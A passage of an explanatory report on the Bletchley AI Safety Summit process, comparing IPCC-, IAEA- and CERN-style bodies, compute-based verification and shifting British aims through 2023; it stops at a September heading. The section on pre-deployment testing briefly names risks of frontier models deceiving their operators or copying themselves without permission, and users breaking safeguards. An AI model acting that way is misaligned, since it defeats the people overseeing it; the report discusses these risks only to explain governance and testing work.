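# Why the Bletchley process produced national AI safety institutes and no international AI body

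## The Bletchley summit and the kinds of international body it might have founded

The British government held the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, convened it. About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), including delegations from the United States and China and people from the leading AI companies. South Korea and France agreed to host the next two summits. The Bletchley process is this series of summits and the institutes, reports and agreements that came out of it. By late 2024 it had produced a group of national AI safety institutes but no international body. The institutes are government-backed organisations that test advanced AI systems and study their risks, usually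 without any power to regulate. An international body here means an organisation that belongs to several states and has its own staff and mandate.

The outcome is puzzling because the prime minister, Sunak (2023), had told technology companies on 12 June, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Some of the press took this as a bid for an institution. The Independent's *Sunak to pitch UK as ‘geographical home’ of AI regulation*, written from the advance briefing, described him as presenting Britain as the potential home of a global regulator. Less than five months later, his government founded the AI Safety Institute, a British body with British funding. The paper that launched it, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), stated that it was "not a regulator". The institute therefore fell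 short of Sunak's stated aim both because it was national and because it would test AI instead of regulating it.

The size of the gap depends on how much one reads into the June speech. Sunak gave his international plan a single sentence and named no organisation, treaty or headquarters. He compared the plan to COP, the annual UN climate conference, which is a meeting of governments, and the only concrete thing he offered in that passage was a summit. He was much more specific about the national project. He cited £100 million for an expert taskforce and announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. That unit, the Frontier AI Taskforce, dated from April 2023 and became the AI Safety Institute in November.

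### Frontier models and testing before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, sets the threshold at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and also includes narrow systems with similarly harmful capabilities. As newer models surpass it, a model can drop out of the category without changing. British officials conceded in the institute's launch paper that the term was contested.

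In pre-deployment testing, a developer gives outside testers access to a model before releasing it so that they can check it for dangerous capabilities. The testers run evaluations, which are systematic attempts to find out what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The UK government initially planned four kinds. Testers would examine whether a model could help a malicious user with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, whether determined users could break its safeguards, and whether it could deceive its operators or copy itself without their permission. They would also look at effects on society, such as bias and manipulation, some of which appear only after release. The results would describe the model, but the institute would not license its release, designate any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions.

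Anyone running such tests needs either the consent of the company that owns the model or a law that compels access, and the institute began with consent alone. Tests for weapons risks also use secret knowledge, which is why the British government argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters. If that is right, it favours agencies whose staff already hold security clearances over an international body with staff from rival states.

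### What the IPCC, the IAEA and CERN do, and where their authority comes from

In 2023, people who wanted an international body for AI usually cited one of three precedents, which have very little in common.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate science for governments but does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer as authors, and thousands of other experts review their drafts. The IPCC (2024) describes its assessments as "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive". Authors may work out what would follow from different choices, but they do not tell ministers which to make. The panel has no treaty of its own. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed their action the same year, according to the IPCC's *Organization* page.

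The reports get their political weight from an unusual approval procedure, which the IPCC (2024) explains in a second fact sheet. Delegates from the 195 member states go through each summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists present to make sure that every change stays consistent with the full report. They discuss the synthesis report section by section and accept the long underlying chapters as a whole. If they cannot reach consensus on a report, the IPCC's principles (1998, since amended) require the panel to explain the differing views and to record them on request. De Pryck observes in *Governmental Approval* that approving the summaries makes the member states active participants in the assessment and gives them ownership of its content. A minister who later objects to a finding is in an awkward position, because their own government agreed to the wording.

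The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspectors to verify that states keep their undertakings to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. It calls the technical measures for this verification safeguards. The agency's Statute, in force since 1957, permits it to apply safeguards but does not oblige members to accept them (IAEA, 2021). For most countries the obligation comes from a separate agreement, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970. Article III of that treaty requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, according to the IAEA's *Legally bound*. The agency's Board of Governors then approves the agreement, which provides the legal basis for inspection in that country.

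What the inspectors may see depends on the type of agreement a state has. A comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have instead made voluntary offers, in which each lists facilities it is willing to open and the agency picks from the list. India, Pakistan and Israel, which are outside the treaty, accept safeguards only on specified items, under what the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* calls item-specific agreements. In July 2021 the agency was implementing comprehensive agreements in 177 states, voluntary offers in five and item-specific agreements in three. Anyone who borrows this model for AI has to account for the fact that the states with the most dangerous technology accepted the lightest inspection. Two of those states,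 the United States and China, are also where most of the leading AI developers work.

States have also agreed to expand the agency's powers over time. After undeclared nuclear material and activities were discovered in two states in the early 1990s, the board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors more information and broader access. By July 2021, 131 of the 177 states with comprehensive agreements had accepted such a protocol.

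CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research in Geneva, builds and runs particle accelerators funded jointly by its member states. Its authority comes from a treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which gives it power over very little beyond its own laboratories. It does not inspect or regulate anyone. Each member has one vote in the governing council and contributes in proportion to its national income. The staff may not take instructions from any government. CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members, with the United States an observer in connection with the Large Hadron Collider. More than 600 institutes and universities use the facilities.

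Some of the convention's terms would not suit AI well. CERN does no military work and must make its results generally available, but a laboratory that learned how a model could help someone build a pathogen could hardly publish the details. The convention also lets members withhold any information they think would harm their security if shared. This exemption probably matters little in particle physics, but in frontier AI it could cover much of what the other members most wanted to know.

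### Four forms that a body for AI could have taken

A treaty organisation with inspectors would have been the most demanding option. States would have had to agree on a rule for AI developers, accept outside verification that developers followed it, and admit international staff to companies on their territory. Nuclear inspectors verify a state's undertaking not to use its nuclear material for weapons, but governments at Bletchley had no equivalent undertaking for AI inspectors to verify. The UK government, as chair, listed common safety standards and "gates" that a model must pass before release among the ideas that participants wanted to discuss at later summits.

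A scientific panel would require much less of its members. It reviews published research, so it doesn't need access to anyone's models, and it can start work without any rules to enforce. Like the IPCC, it would have standing because governments accept its findings as a fair account of the research. Its weakness for AI is that companies hold much of the evidence about the newest models, so a panel that reads only published work would get that evidence late or never.

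States could also have paid for a jointly owned laboratory with its own computers and researchers, governed by a council of members. It could have studied safety problems that companies neglect, or even built advanced models itself. It would have had authority only over its own work, so private developers could have carried on as before.

The remaining possibility is a common testing centre, the least familiar kind of body because it looks like an ordinary national agency. One government founds, staffs and pays for a testing institute, companies let it examine their models, and other governments rely on its results instead of repeating the tests. This arrangement needs no treaty. The UK government came close to describing it when it promised to share the outcomes of its institute's evaluations with other countries where companies would deploy the models, provided it could do so "safely, securely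 and appropriately". The UK, as host, would decide whether that condition was met.

A common testing centre can therefore do international work without meeting the definition of an international body. Other governments have no vote on its budget, its priorities or its existence, which makes it quick to set up but insecure for everyone except the host. Britain has since used its freedom as host to change the organisation, which is now the UK government's *AI Security Institute* and part of the Cabinet Office. Britain's hopes shifted between these forms during 2023, but the change was easy to miss because the word "global" could describe each of them.

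### What the governments agreed

On 1 November, 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), describes the group inconsistently, as 28 countries "including" the EU in one place and 28 countries "as well as" the EU in another. The list of names shows that the second description is correct.

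The governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or loss of control, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They held that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including testing. Their own agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", cooperating where appropriate and accepting that national approaches might differ. They also resolved to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

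The Bletchley Declaration is not legally binding, and a government that ignored every line of it would break no law. A week after the summit, the technology ministry told Parliament that 28 governments had "signed" the Declaration, a word that suggests a treaty (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). CERN's convention, which is a treaty, has articles on ratification, entry into force, financial contributions, disputes, withdrawal and members who fail to meet their obligations. The Declaration has no such provisions. In it, governments only affirm, recognise, resolve and encourage. Michael Frank called it a "statement of intent" in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. He still thought it valuable that China had accepted a common language for discussing the risks.

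The drafters did not prepare for a new organisation either. They used the phrase "existing international fora" four times, though they left open the possibility of a new body by writing of "existing and new" collaboration between states in the passage on scientific research. That same day, the South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, called for an international AI organisation under the United Nations.

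On the second day, in a closed session on safety testing, AI companies and a smaller group of governments agreed the testing statement, a non-binding text that gave governments a role in testing frontier models before and after release. British officials called the governments they had invited to that session like-minded countries, and China was not among them. The governments committed to developing public testing and research "depending on their circumstances", while the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. All the countries at the summit also welcomed the State of the Science report, a scientific assessment led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that later appeared as the International AI Safety Report. Like an IPCC assessment, it was to summarise existing research and recommend no policies, but it was organised differently. A British ministry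 commissioned it, the new British institute housed its secretariat, and representatives of the participating countries sat on a panel that advised the writers.

The table lists the main steps from Sunak's speech to the first meeting of the network through which national institutes and equivalent bodies agreed to cooperate.

| Date | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2023 | Sunak speaks of Britain as the home of global AI safety regulation |
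| 4 September 2023 | The UK government publishes five aims for the summit, none of them a new international body |
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak announces a British AI safety institute |
| 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration |
| 1 November 2023 | US Vice President Kamala Harris announces an American institute, as CSIS reported |
| 2 November 2023 | Like-minded countries and AI companies agree the testing statement |
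| 2 November 2023 | Countries at the summit back the State of the Science report |
| 2 November 2023 | Britain launches its AI Safety Institute |
| April 2024 | Britain and the United States sign a memorandum on joint testing |
| May 2024 | Bengio's group publishes an interim version of its report |
| May 2024 | Governments meeting in Seoul agree to form the network of institutes |
| 23 October 2024 | New Zealand joins the Bletchley Declaration |
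| November 2024 | The network holds its first meeting, in San Francisco |

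## The 2023 proposals for an IPCC, an IAEA or a CERN for AI

Most people who called for an international AI body in 2023 wanted to start with a scientific panel, with voluntary steps by companies or with national regulators, and to add stronger international powers later, if at all. They did not expect a body with inspectors to exist soon. Their plans were closer to what governments did at Bletchley than the comparisons with the IAEA and CERN suggest. The main difference is that most of the plans also included a permanent organisation, which the summit did not create.

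### The calls for an AI inspectorate

In *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence eventually. They used the term for future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence, which is AI that matches people across most mental work. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, eventually including OpenAI's own. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test for compliance with safety standards, restrict how widely a developer deployed a model and dictate how securely the developer had to guard it.

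This would have been a large concession. Companies would have opened their most valuable property to outsiders and accepted limits on its release, and governments would have let an international body impose those limits on their territory. But the three authors placed this concession well in the future. They wanted no licences or audits for models below the threshold, and they thought existing systems posed risks in line with those of other internet technologies. By their account, the authority would have had nothing to inspect in 2023. They also wanted it to concentrate on existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of humanity, and to let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say.

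They proposed that companies first voluntarily adopt some of what such an agency might later require, that individual countries then make it compulsory, and that the international authority follow. Britain's institute, which tested models with the companies' consent, fits the early part of this sequence quite well.

OpenAI also suggested two ideas that went further than inspection. Major governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many existing development efforts, or the leading developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grew each year, with the new organisation backing the agreement.

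On 12 June 2023, the day of Sunak's London speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was "favorable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, Global News reported. Fortune (2023) reported that he described the IAEA as an agency based on knowledge that also has some regulatory powers. He later welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity along these lines, according to the United Nations. He acknowledged in June that only member states could create such a body, but he could appoint an advisory board on AI himself and planned to do so in September.

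### The proposal for a scientific panel

Two weeks before the summit, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed a much less demanding body in the Financial Times. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023) argued that lawmakers did not yet understand what AI was, how fast it was developing or where the main risks lay, and needed to learn this before regulating it. The proposed International Panel on AI Safety would regularly assess what models could do, what risks they posed and what they might be able to do in three years. Like the IPCC, it would do no primary research and propose no policies.

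Eight days later they and five others, among them Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published a fuller design, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). Under its seven principles, the panel would bring in experts from around the world, work from evidence, deal only with safety and security, and protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt able to share details. It would also have no regulatory or policymaking authority, develop internationally recognised benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), and have stable funding to keep its analysis independent.

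The panel that Suleyman and Schmidt proposed would have required companies to give up very little. They hoped that a trusted panel would create an expectation that developers report to it, even before any law required them to. If a company refused full access, the panel would rely on public information. States would have had to fund the panel and take its findings seriously.

The design left out the line-by-line approval that gives governments a stake in the IPCC's summaries. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted computer scientists and researchers to staff and lead their panel, not diplomats or political appointees. This would have made the panel faster and harder to politicise, but governments would have had less reason to treat its conclusions as their own. The fuller design, by seven authors, listed broad international support, governance and long-term funding among the questions still open, all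 of which an intergovernmental structure is meant to settle.

They also expected the panel to work alongside "a network of safety institutes" that would do research directly. They published this on 27 October, the day after Sunak announced the British institute. So the people who lobbied hardest for a panel just before the summit did not see national institutes as a substitute for it. Governments then built the institutes and commissioned the State of the Science report without setting up a permanent panel to produce it.

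Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, suggested following all three precedents in sequence. He told Milmo (2023), in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, that oversight could start with a body like the IPCC and "build up from there" to an equivalent of CERN for research on AI safety, and then "maybe" "one day" to an equivalent of the IAEA that would audit models. He gave no dates and did not explain what would trigger each step. He also told The Guardian that none of these analogies was directly applicable to AI.

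In the same interview Hassabis imagined models earning a safety Kitemark, the British symbol for certified products, by passing 1,000 or even 10,000 tests. The Guardian noted that the guidelines of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce might become an international benchmark for testing. Such a benchmark would be a version of the common testing centre. By February 2025 Hassabis was less hopeful about wider agreement. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said that rules for AI work only when most nations accept them and that this was getting harder to achieve.

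### Four institutions in place of three analogies

A body that copied the IPCC, the IAEA or CERN whole would have taken on some jobs that AI does not need and missed others that it does. To avoid this, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., July 2023) first identified eight jobs, from safety research to the control of inputs such as chips, and then sorted them into four possible institutions. The eleven researchers who wrote it included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Yoshua Bengio, who later led the State of the Science report.

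| Institution | Precedents | What it would do | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC | Assess the evidence on risks and opportunities | Little existing research; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | IAEA; International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO); Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering | Set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | Slow standard-setting; weak incentives to join; uncertainty over which systems to cover |
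| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Acquire or develop advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it | Spread of dangerous capabilities; lack of infrastructure in recipient countries |
| AI Safety Project | CERN; the ITER fusion experiment | Carry out safety research on a large scale | Companies' reluctance to give access; loss of safety researchers from the companies |

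The paper did not claim that these were the best groupings, and it raised doubts about every one. The most recent IPCC assessment it cited had 234 scientists as authors and drew on 14,000 papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was still scarce. The paper also raised the concern that a commission with members from many countries would struggle to agree on anything meaningful. It suggested that a less formal advisory panel, with less political authority, might suit the pace of the technology better. The State of the Science report was closer to such a panel than to the commission.

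For the governance organisation, Ho and colleagues described several levels of monitoring. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An international body could review each state's regulation, as ICAO does for aviation, or find and inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive. They also saw a choice between a small club of states, which could act quickly on urgent risks but might find it harder to bring in other countries later, and a broad membership, which might matter more in the long run.

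The CERN-like safety project would probably have begun with the American and British governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups, because these took the risks most seriously. In July 2023, Ho and colleagues suggested that Britain's planned Foundation Model Taskforce "could emerge" as a multilateral effort. They thought it might conduct safety research or possibly even develop frontier systems, though they described it as still exploratory. The taskforce was later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and then became Britain's national institute.

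### Certifying states and not firms

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023), researchers led by Robert Trager of the University of Oxford set out a detailed proposal for an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies or individual models. They left out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which they expected to need separate rules. They modelled the organization on ICAO, the FATF and the International Maritime Organization, which all work mainly through national authorities. Ho and colleagues point out that in aviation, states can close their airspace to flights from non-compliant countries.

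The scheme would have worked in six steps:

1. The leading AI states set up domestic regulators and help other countries build similar ones.
2. A group of aligned states founds the organisation, which writes minimum standards together with the national regulators.
3. Each member turns the standards into domestic law. In the authors' example, a state must license large models, the firms that train them and the data centres that supply the computing power.
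4. The organisation checks whether the state has adopted the standards and can reliably enforce them. The FATF does something similar when it assesses countries against 11 outcomes in the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing.
5. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them chips and other inputs.
6. The organisation can make these trade bans a condition of certification, so that a state which refuses to enforce them loses its own certificate.

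The last step addresses a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a state that breaks the rules is costly, so each government would rather leave it to another. If every member has already written the bans into law, the punishment happens by default, and governments that want to spare the offender have to organise to change the rules. Trager and colleagues admitted that such an agreement could unravel if a few key markets left. The same problem would have arisen if the United States had never joined, because the members would have had to exclude products that relied on many of the world's leading models, at considerable cost.

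Under the licensing example, companies would have had to accept considerable oversight from their own governments. Before training a large model, a developer would have told its national regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use. The developer or a third party would then have evaluated the system's risks, and the regulator would have controlled access to the finished model. States would have given up some freedom over regulation and trade, but they would not have had to admit international inspectors to their leading companies. A small state without enough experts could, however, have asked the organisation to monitor firms on its behalf.

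Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement largely to protect secrets. They thought that if an international body examined the most advanced firms, knowledge of how to build the systems would probably leak. But the standards themselves could also reveal secrets. If researchers in one country found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, dangerous models would fall below the existing threshold. Their government could recommend lowering it, but explaining why would alert rivals to the discovery. They suggested that the organisation could accept such a recommendation without the technical explanation, or handle the information as the IAEA handles material from intelligence services. They expected these measures to help but not to solve the problem.

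They also proposed that a global summit, like the one Britain was about to host, agree on milestones for the new regime, and that governments settle its structure within six months. In a shorter summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggested that just a few major players could start the regime. Counted from Bletchley, the six months would have ended in early May 2024. Governments met in Seoul later that month and agreed to form a network of national institutes.

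### One model under three kinds of body

To illustrate the differences, suppose a company in California has trained a model, M, and plans to release it in eight weeks. The company's own tests suggest that M could help someone with basic biology training make a dangerous virus. Its managers believe their safeguards will prevent this, but outside experts might disagree.

An IPCC-type panel would learn only what the company published about M or chose to share in confidence. If the company said nothing, the panel might not know that M existed until its release. Its scientists could later compare M with other models, conclude that current systems make biological attacks easier and publish this in their next assessment. A government might then pass a law in time for M's successor, but the panel could not delay the release of M.

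An IAEA-type authority with the powers OpenAI described could learn of M during training, because the project would have crossed the computing-power threshold. Its inspectors would test M before release, find the problem with the virus and see how well the safeguards held. They could then keep M off the market or limit its use, and require the company to guard it more closely against theft.

The real IAEA has less power than the authority OpenAI proposed. It refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The nuclear powers also choose which facilities to offer for inspection, so under a similar arrangement the United States could have left the company's data centre off its list, and the inspectors would never have seen M. For OpenAI's authority to restrict deployment, the United States would have had to grant it that power over a company on US territory.

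A CERN-type laboratory would get access to M only if the company signed an agreement. Ho and colleagues explain that the access researchers need depends on their work. They can develop tests by sending the model questions over the internet, but to study its internal workings they need its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone with a copy can use to run it. They may be able to do some of that research on older, less sensitive models. The laboratory might find a way around M's safeguards and help the company fix the flaw, but the company would still decide when to release M. The laboratory could halt only its own experiments and any models it had built.

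Under the certification scheme, an American regulator would examine M and could refuse it a licence, and the international organisation would examine the regulator. If the regulator approved M in breach of the standards, the organisation could withdraw America's certificate and trigger the trade bans, but probably only after people had started using M.

### What a nuclear-style inspector would count

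Nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium, which have weight and give off radiation, and if some of the material leaves a plant, less remains. A trained model is a file that someone can copy without removing the original, so an inspector who found the original in place would not know whether another copy existed elsewhere. An "IAEA for AI" therefore needs to specify what its inspectors would count.

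*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the IAEA as a model, but most of the analyses also stress its limits. One objection they raise is that inspectors may be unable to monitor software that spreads easily and changes quickly. Others are that private companies dominate AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from the start, and that AI may develop faster than an institution can respond. Some works add that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

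The usual reply is that inspectors could count computing hardware. Developers train frontier models on large numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers. According to Hatz, Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that focusing on chips might make verification no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed, provided governments develop the technical methods and institutions in advance. Girish Sastry and colleagues made a similar case in a 2024 study for governing AI through hardware, which is easier to control than data or algorithms.

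The thresholds that Trager and colleagues suggested show how this accounting could work. The paper proposed licences for models trained with more than about 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetical steps of training, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The number of operations in a training run cannot exceed the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach 10^24 operations, and 100 chips would take more than nine months. An inspector who knew how many chips a site had and how long they had been running could therefore work out the largest model it could have trained.

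To make the count reliable, Trager and colleagues wanted data centres to account for every advanced chip they bought and to report customers who trained frontier models. They also suggested exploring a register of chip owners, with a unique identifier for each chip. They wanted the reports on customers partly because a developer could still try to split one training run between several sites that were each below the threshold.

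Hardware is still a weaker basis for inspection than uranium. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues concede that chips are not radioactive, so a hidden store of them is harder to detect. They also see no direct nuclear parallel to releasing a model's weights. Once the weights are public, other people can use the model without repeating the training, and running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

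Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective as training gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later. Part of the saving comes from better algorithms, which reduce the number of operations needed, so a dangerous model that once exceeded the threshold could eventually be trained below it.

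Inspectors can also learn only that someone has trained a large model by counting chips. To find out whether the model can help someone make a virus, they have to test it, which again raises the problem of access. The hardware argument convincingly answers the claim that inspectors would have nothing to count, but it is much weaker support for the idea that an international body could judge whether a particular model is safe.

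The political objections are harder to answer with technology. Several writers Hatz reviews contrast the shared alarm after the bombing of Hiroshima with the disagreement about AI's dangers. Even that alarm did not produce international control. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz discusses, think Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In their view, the later non-proliferation treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop the weapons from spreading further.

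Trager and colleagues likewise thought that the leading powers' interests diverged more in AI than in nuclear energy, where all of them wanted to keep other states from acquiring weapons. Hatz still defends the comparison, partly because learning why a nuclear arrangement would fail for AI is useful. Many of the scholars she reviews reject copying any single institution directly, and some expect several overlapping bodies instead. In 2023, an inspectorate with a cap on training would have faced the same difficulty as the Baruch Plan, because the cap could have kept other countries behind the American companies then in the lead.

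## How Britain's aim changed between June and November 2023

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence would eventually need "something like an IAEA". Nine days later, The Guardian's *UK should play leading role on global AI guidelines* (2023) reported that British government sources had dismissed a new international organisation as unrealistic. They said Britain wanted instead to help coordinate the separate efforts of European, Asian and American regulators. Three days after that report, The Times reported that Downing Street was considering a global AI authority in London.

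Officials may have disagreed with one another, or someone may have changed their mind that week. The most ambitious versions of the British plan come from anonymous sources. Speeches and official documents describe much more modest versions, so the table gives the kind of evidence for each step.

| Date in 2023 | British position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May | A new international organisation is not realistic | Unnamed government sources |
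| 3 June | Downing Street is considering an AI authority in London on the model of the IAEA | Unnamed minister and government source |
| 7–8 June | Sunak hopes for a global regulator or watchdog in London, in some accounts with a research body like CERN | Unnamed sources, or none given |
| 7–8 June | Sunak offers to host a summit and speaks of a "global architecture for regulation" | On the record |
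| 12 June | Sunak wants Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation | On the record |
| 22 September | Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, wants the taskforce to become permanent, "with an international offer" | On the record |
| 25 September | Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, expects an agreement between nations | On the record |
| September or October | Donelan denies that Britain wants to set up a global regulator | Undated second-hand summary |
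| 3 October | Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, rules out "a single new international institution" | On the record |
| October | The draft summit agenda names an "AI Safety Institute" | Leaked draft |
| October | Britain proposes an international expert panel and an annual report | Leaked draft |
| 26 October | Sunak announces a British institute | On the record |
| November | Some officials had hoped that other countries would back the taskforce as a testing hub | Press report without a named source |
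| 2 November | Sunak calls the British institute a "global hub on AI safety" | On the record |

### June: a regulator, a watchdog or a research centre

The Press Trust of India, a news agency, summarised the Times story for readers abroad. Eastern Mirror's *UK PM Rishi Sunak planning global AI watchdog* (2023) credits both the agency and The Times, and The Tribune's *Sunak planning global AI watchdog* has a longer version of the same text. According to this account, Downing Street was considering several ideas, including an authority in London modelled on the IAEA. The plans were at an early stage, and the government might recruit quickly if Sunak went ahead. An unnamed minister argued that Britain would be "the best place" for any new body because many leading companies already had a strong presence there. The unnamed government source said only that Sunak was "very alive to the need for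 international alignment", which did not commit him to creating a regulator.

Other outlets described different bodies. ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) mentioned hopes for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre in the style of CERN. Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK in His Meeting* (2023) said Sunak hoped for "a global watchdog in London". Neither gave a source. The Japan Times cited "sources" for its claim that Sunak wanted a future global regulator in London. Manila Bulletin's *UK PM in US to discuss tech, Ukraine with Biden* has almost the same sentence, so both papers probably ran the same agency story.

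The trade magazine Information Age, in *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator*, expected talks about a research hub as well as a regulator. It quoted an unnamed Sunak ally, from the Financial Times, who put "agreeing a joint approach and ensuring international alignment" first. Sajid Javid, a former chancellor, was more direct. He thought that the IAEA and CERN models both suited Sunak's plans, because "you need a regulator and also ethical research backed by western governments". Javid was no longer a minister, however, so his support does not show that the government had adopted the idea.

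The most elaborate version came from the Wilson Center, a think-tank in Washington. Its *Sunak Meets with Biden* said Sunak would propose a "grand plan" with three parts: a summit in London, a watchdog similar to the IAEA and an international research body "under the auspices of CERN". It gave no source for this. The last part also fits poorly with the others, because CERN is in Geneva and belongs to its member states, so a research body under its control would have done little to establish Britain as a home for international AI institutions.

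A regulator, a watchdog like the IAEA and a laboratory like CERN would each have needed different staff, money and agreements between states, so a government seriously preparing one of them would have had to choose. Nothing in the June reports suggests that Britain had chosen.

The reports are also not all independent, since some are reposts or share agency copy. Removing the duplicates leaves The Times, the Financial Times, one agency story and the unsourced lines from ITV, Bloomberg and the Wilson Center, some of which may have come from the same conversations with Downing Street. They are decent evidence that people close to Sunak were discussing an international body in early June, but poor evidence of which body he wanted or how much he wanted it.

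### What Sunak asked for in public

Sunak came closest to publicly endorsing an institution in broadcast interviews in Washington. He thought Britain was well placed to lead work on a "global architecture for regulation", according to the Press Association copy in LBC's *US looking to UK to lead the effort on AI regulation talks* (2023). He cited Britain's research, its companies and its ability "to put regulation in place" quickly. A global architecture could include a central regulator, but it could also mean a set of national regulators that follow common rules.

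Sunak was also defending Britain's standing. According to ITV News, reporters asked him why other countries should listen to a "mid-size country" on AI regulation, and he answered that no other country except the United States had brought together the three leading developers of language models. Bloomberg noted that Britain, now outside the European Union, had been absent the month before when American and EU officials met in Sweden to discuss rules for AI. A London headquarters would have answered such doubts, which gave Sunak's allies a reason to talk about one before anyone had designed it.

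When Sunak met Biden on 8 June, he publicly asked for a summit. Asked at their press conference how regulating AI would differ from the world's efforts on climate change, Sunak pointed to the annual COP meetings and said AI needed the "same spirit of urgency". Biden said he was looking to Britain to lead an effort that autumn to put together "a group of nations to deal with how do we deal with this" (*The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, 2023). Neither man mentioned a regulator in London. The Atlantic Declaration, the economic agreement they announced that day, committed Britain to hosting the summit. The law firm Akin Gump's summary of it, *UK Signs Atlantic Declaration* (2023), doesn't mention a new AI organisation either.

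Downing Street's account of the meeting, quoted by LBC, referred only to speeding up "international co-operation". Officials were already describing the summit as a chance for "like-minded countries" to come together, a narrower group than a global regulator would need. Sunak could still have proposed a regulator in private and been turned down, and both governments would then have had good reason to keep quiet about it.

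Sunak gave his London Tech Week speech four days later. Downing Street had released the "geographical home" line to journalists beforehand. In Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023), Press Association correspondent Patrick Daly wrote that Sunak was positioning Britain as "a potential home of a global regulator". The Independent used the same description under the same headline, almost certainly from Daly's copy. Both articles therefore reflect one journalist's interpretation of a line about regulation, and they do not separately confirm that Sunak wanted Britain to host a regulator.

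The interpretation was reasonable, since "geographical home" suggests an institution with a physical location. But Sunak said it straight after promising the summit, and he summed up that part of his strategy as "to lead overseas". A country could also claim to be the home of global regulation if it hosted the negotiations that produced the rules, or if it housed the testers that other countries' regulators relied on. The June speech is compatible with all three meanings.

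### September: a permanent taskforce with something to offer

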